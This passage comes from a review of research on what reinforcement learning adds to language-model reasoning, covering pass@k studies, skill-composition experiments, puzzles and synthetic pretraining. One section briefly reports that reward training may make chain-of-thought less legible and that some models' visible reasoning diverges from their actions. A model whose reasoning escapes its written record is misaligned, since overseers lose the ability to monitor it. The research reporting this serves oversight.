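With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They concluded that reward mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and that the methods of the time narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, widened that range.

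*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a small model got right only after reward training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training improved reasoning modestly, but better answer formatting had a much larger effect.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and argues that all such methods are "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides". The pass@k results don't establish this, because they cover only particular training runs on problems that the base models could sometimes solve.

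It is also unclear what it means for a model to already contain a solution. An untrained Sokoban network that chooses among four moves at random will produce any given 30-move solution about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so in a formal sense reward only made some move sequences more likely than others. But training also gave the DRC a map of routes and rules for extending them, which its random starting parameters did not contain.

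### Solutions that the starting model did not find

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the question on a puzzle where they could check every step. The puzzle has 20 symbols, and each can expand into certain strings. A *contraction* reverses this by replacing a string with its symbol. For example, if the rules allow the contractions ae → c and bc → a, then bae contracts to bc and then to a. They pretrained a transformer from random parameters on chains of single expansions and contractions. In the reward stage, the network had to reduce a string to a target symbol within 256 tokens, and earned 1 point if the final symbol was right.

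For the harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long to fit. The pretrained network solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, it solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several steps into one, for example by writing bae → a directly. Training first improved the single contractions, and the merged ones overtook them only after about 12,500 updates.

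The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so an attempt could succeed despite containing an invalid step. Training that simply imitated successful attempts picked up many invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Its update for a given kind of step is proportional to

share of successful attempts that contain it − share of failed attempts that contain it

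Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in a smaller share of the successes (50%) than of the failures (75%), whereas imitation would copy it from the two successes that used it. Failed attempts therefore help to separate valid steps from invalid ones.

The experiment also worked with a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits. After reward training, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits whose ordinary solutions were too long, using at most 16 attempts. Before that training, it had rarely solved such circuits even with 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, it correctly used a kind of shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

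In both tasks the difficulty came from a limit on length. The starting models may have been able to solve many of the problems in more steps, in which case they learned a shorter procedure from reward. This is a real addition, but a narrower one than learning to solve a kind of problem for which the model has no method.

### Enough success to learn from

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes whether a starting model can carry out each skill in a task separately from whether it ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts. Qu tested three small language models on artificial tasks that required combining skills. Some versions carried out every skill reliably but gained nothing from reward training, because they never produced a complete solution during it. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, these versions occasionally succeeded,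 and reward training then improved them substantially.

GRPO compares the rewards of attempts at the same problem, so a group of 16 attempts that all fail provides no training signal. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 56% of groups contain at least one success. With a chance of one in 1,000, the share falls to 1.6%. With a chance of one in 100,000, it falls to about one group in 6,250, and nearly all the computation goes to groups that don't contribute to training.

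This distinction resolves much of the apparent conflict. On problems that a base model sometimes solves, reward can raise the success rate without adding a new method, as in most of the results of Yue and colleagues. If the model has the parts of a solution and occasionally combines them, reward can turn that combination into a reliable procedure. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that what reward adds depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do.

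Pretraining is only one source of early success. The DRC had its points for single boxes, and probably some easy training levels.

### Single skills or combined tasks?

If reward can combine skills, it matters how a model should acquire them. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied questions that need two skills: recalling facts from training and reading new facts from the prompt. One question asks for the occupation of a business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall who the partner is and what they do. All the people were invented, so the model could not have seen these facts in its original pretraining.

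They first gave a language model with 1.5 billion parameters supervised training, either on the two skills separately or on questions that combined them. They then tested it on combined questions:

| Supervised training | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Sequences with an untrained relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

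Next, they trained models with reward on 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned both skills separately nearly doubled its score on all three tests. Models that had learned only one skill did not generalise well. Models that had trained on a few combined questions started from about the same score but hardly improved.

Cheng and colleagues also repeated the pass@k test. When the starting model had been trained on the two skills separately, the reward-trained version stayed well ahead of it even at 512 attempts. When the starting model had instead had supervised training on combined questions, it caught up with the reward-trained version within 32 attempts. The same reward stage therefore seemed to add new solutions in the first case and only strengthen existing ones in the second.

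Training with reward also changed the model's errors. Before it, the model with separate skills made 86% of its first errors on facts from the prompt, on average less than a fifth of the way through the reasoning. Afterwards, 70% of first errors were failures of recall, and they came about 72% of the way through. This suggests that the model learned from reward to link facts from the prompt with recalled facts, and that its main remaining problem was missing knowledge.

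Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, compared different kinds of reward training. Their tasks applied functions to strings of text, feeding the output of one into the next. All the models had the same supervised training on three-step problems, then 300 steps of reward training. Accuracy on new four-step problems was 4.8% before reward training, 14.8% after reward training on single functions, and 42.6% after reward training on three-step problems.

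In another test, they removed every problem that used 8 of the 24 functions from the reward stage. Adding those functions back one at a time improved performance on longer problems only slightly, while adding combinations that contained them restored much of the lost performance. Supervised training had covered all 24 functions, so that training alone was not enough for the model to use a function well in a new combination.

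He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry with data structures such as arrays and search trees. A single-skill task might ask a model to insert one number into a list, while a combined task might ask it to insert a number, delete another and insert a third while tracking the list. Rewarding models for single operations improved those operations but barely helped with combined tasks, whereas rewarding them for combined tasks improved both. The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to merge later. With these branching tasks, every model was nearly perfect on the single operations, but the accuracy of the model that had practised only those fell to almost zero on larger combined tasks.

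They explain this with a bound on the chance of failure:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on the single-skill training tasks, and C measures how poorly those tasks cover the situations that arise during a combined task. If a ten-step task contains the same mix of situations as the training tasks, C is 10, and an error rate of 1% allows at most a 10% chance of failure. If instead one situation has a 5% chance of arising at each step but makes up only 0.5% of training, C is at least 100, and the bound guarantees nothing at the same error rate. A model can be 99% accurate in training and still perform poorly in the situations that arise when skills are combined.

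The comparison may overstate the asymmetry. He and colleagues trained both models for the same number of steps, but a combined task with ten operations gives ten times as much practice as a task with one. The extra practice is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the model trained on single skills was already nearly perfect on the operations in the branching task.

### Where the studies conflict

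Cheng and colleagues recommend teaching skills separately, while the two 2026 studies favour combined tasks. These positions do not conflict on the reward stage, because Cheng and colleagues also rewarded the model only for combined questions. The model learned the separate skills through supervised training, and it performed poorly until it practised combining them.

The findings on the supervised stage are harder to reconcile. Kong and colleagues found that models generalised better after supervised training on combined problems than after supervised training on single functions. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, training with reward added little after supervised training on combined questions.

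Task design probably explains much of this. Kong and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar functions. The closest equivalent in Cheng and colleagues' work was new sequences of familiar relations, and there too supervised training on combined questions did far better before the reward stage (76% against 28%). This supervised training failed mainly on questions with an untrained relation, which the string experiments did not test.

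The overlap between supervised training and the reward stage may also matter. Kong and colleagues found that reward helped least with new combinations when supervised training had already covered all the combinations in the reward stage, and most when the two stages shared none. Cheng and colleagues split one collection of combined questions between the stages, so their reward stage often repeated familiar sequences. Training on separate skills left the model to discover those sequences. Neither group tested this explanation on the other's task.

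These results also qualify the earlier argument that reward may fail to produce steps the model can recombine. Reward can teach a model to combine steps, but it works much better when training already requires combining them.

### Structures that need look-ahead

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, skipped the supervised stage and rewarded pretrained language models for solving Countdown, a puzzle in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a set of numbers to reach a target. With 6, 1, 3 and 4 and a target of 24, one solution is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4).

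After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, the models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six, given 32 attempts per puzzle. This is evidence of horizon generalisation. To test compositional generalisation, Park and colleagues removed every puzzle of the form A ÷ B + C from training, along with its four-number extensions. The model still learned to use these forms. The base model could already write them but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, so the model learned when a form was useful through training with reward.

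Solutions with the same number of operations were not equally easy to learn. The table shows how often a four-number solution was correct when its final operation was a division, for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters:

| Numbers on each side of the final division | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| two ÷ two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| three ÷ one | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| one ÷ three | 61% | 76% | 80% |

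In a "one ÷ three" solution such as 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), the model writes "6 ÷" before the expression in brackets, so it has to plan for that expression to equal a quarter. Solutions of this shape were the last to become reliable. Models with supervised training learned the shapes in a different order, so Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to learning from reward rather than to the puzzle itself.

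This account fits the larger models less well. The gap between the two unbalanced shapes was 16 percentage points in the smallest model but only 3 in the largest. For subtraction, the largest model did slightly better on the shape that needs look-ahead. A model can also work out a solution in its written reasoning before it gives the final expression, so the symbols may not appear in the order the model found them.

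### A medium to think in

Written reasoning lets a language model store such intermediate results and make extra passes through its layers. A 30-layer model that answers immediately does 30 layers of sequential processing before the first word of its answer. If it first writes 200 tokens, each depending on the one before, it can do about 6,000. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that current reasoning models use written reasoning extensively for this purpose.

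A model can stop using this medium. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to identify which of several vectors is perpendicular to a given one. They compared reward training alone with supervised training on only the answers, followed by reward training.

| Training | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
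| none beyond pretraining | 88% | 89% |
| reward only | 94% | 93% |
| answers, then reward | 100% | 80% |

The model trained on bare answers gave its choice without writing any steps, and training with reward did not restore them. As in the problem of early success, reward cannot strengthen written reasoning that the model never produces. Reward alone improved the base model by only four points on new problems, so the experiment is stronger evidence that training on bare answers does harm than that reward helps.

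The language a model learns in pretraining is also readable to people, but reward does not require it to be. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that written reasoning may become harder to follow as developers rely more on reward for outcomes, because that reward does little to favour legibility. The paper also points to new designs that carry out longer reasoning in a network's internal state rather than in words. *Monitorability Is Trainable* collects examples from leading models where the visible reasoning diverges from the answer or action that follows. These examples suggest that some of the relevant computation in existing systems already happens outside the text, though they don't measure how much a model can do without writing.

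A medium for thought need not be language. The DRC uses a grid of memory, which has an advantage over text because the network can change a route in place, while a language model can correct a line only by writing another. But the grid has one cell for each square of a board, so it suits that kind of puzzle, whereas text can hold an equation, a list of cases or a plan for a journey.

### Learning to reason before learning language

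Han and colleagues argue that pretraining should not start with language. A model can often predict the next word by using associations between words, without learning the procedure that produced the text. Human text also tends to leave out some of the steps behind its conclusions. They suspect that language pretraining therefore leaves a model with reasoning habits that later reward training cannot easily change.

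One proposal is to train a network with reward from the outset. Trial and error over ordinary text would be hopeless, since a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶ sequences of ten tokens, whereas a vocabulary of ten symbols allows 10¹⁰. The network would therefore begin with artificial tasks that use few symbols and gradually move to larger vocabularies and harder tasks. To apply it to language, the designers would keep its middle layers and adapt its input and output layers. The network would also use a short context and learn to read from and write to an external memory, which would keep its knowledge separate from its reasoning.

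Han and colleagues have tested parts of this idea. On a nine-by-nine Go board, an agent trained by reward from scratch won every game against one that had only imitated strong human players. It also won 66% of games against an agent that imitated humans first and then trained with reward. But that agent's training included a penalty for moving away from its human-like starting policy, and when the penalty was five times as large, the agent trained from scratch won 92%. Because the penalty affects the outcome, the result does not isolate the effect of imitation. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, the two agents might end up equally good.

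Go also has a small set of legal moves and a clear winner. AlphaZero, which inspired the proposal, relied on built-in search, and the vector experiment started from a pretrained language model. Neither experiment tests whether reasoning that a network learns from reward on artificial tasks would carry over to language.

### Pretraining on generated programs

Pretraining can also use artificial data, without any reward. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) searches for programs that generate useful training data. A language model writes a program that produces sequences of abstract symbols, with no English words. A small transformer trains on these sequences and then on the task of interest. If it does better than before, the search keeps the program and the language model rewrites it.

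The search drew on 28 simple kinds of rule, such as matching brackets, copying or sorting a sequence, and tracking the contents of a stack. To compare the resulting programs fairly, Gu and colleagues trained new transformers with 0.69 million parameters for 60,000 steps on each kind of data. All the transformers then had 10,000 steps of training on the task itself. The table shows the percentage of new problems they solved:

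| Data before the task | 8-puzzle | Sokoban | Blocksworld | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| programs from the search | 24.6 | 8.6 | 21.6 | 16.1 |
| the language model's first program | 15.6 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 15.6 |
| hand-written program | 17.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.6 |
| none | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

(The 8-puzzle is a sliding-tile puzzle, and Blocksworld is about restacking blocks.)

The transformers learned the tasks through supervised training on reference solutions, which were the shortest possible ones for the three puzzles that require a sequence of moves. The experiment therefore shows that artificial data can prepare a network to learn plans from examples. It did not test whether such data can prepare a network to discover plans from reward.

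The useful preparation seems quite general. In one test, Gu and colleagues hid Blocksworld from the language model, which saw only its own programs and their scores. It wrote no rules about planning, yet the transformers solved 19.6% of the problems, nearly as many as before. Programs from a search for better prediction of encyclopedia text also helped with the puzzles. Practice in nesting, copying and tracking a changing state may be what carries over.

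Part of the benefit may be only that networks learn faster. Most were still improving when the task training stopped, and on text the advantage shrank with longer training. The Blocksworld results also varied greatly, and only six of nine runs reached the accuracy at which a network began to solve problems. The method still depends on human language, although its training data contains none, because a language model wrote the programs and the rules it started from came from earlier research. Gu and colleagues describe a method by Cowsik and colleagues (2026) that goes further by training a transformer through reward to write programs whose outputs are just hard enough for another network to learn from.

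The best pretrained transformers solved 8.6% of seven-by-seven Sokoban levels with two boxes. The DRC did much better on larger levels without pretraining. It also had far more practice and saw the board after every move, while the transformers had 5,000 training problems and had to write out a whole plan at once. The comparison can't separate the effects of architecture, practice and feedback, but it shows that pretraining is not the only way to prepare a network to plan.

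The symbol-puzzle experiments of Abdulsalam and colleagues come closer to testing reward training after pretraining without human text. The arrangement of the pretraining data mattered more than how often each skill appeared. When the researchers kept the overall share of contractions the same but made consecutive contractions rarer, the network developed far fewer merged steps during reward training. It needed to have seen contractions in sequence, much as the language models needed practice with combinations. But the pretraining used the same symbols and rules as the later task, so these experiments don't test whether general-purpose artificial data could prepare a network to learn an unfamiliar planning task from reward alone, as Han and colleagues hope.
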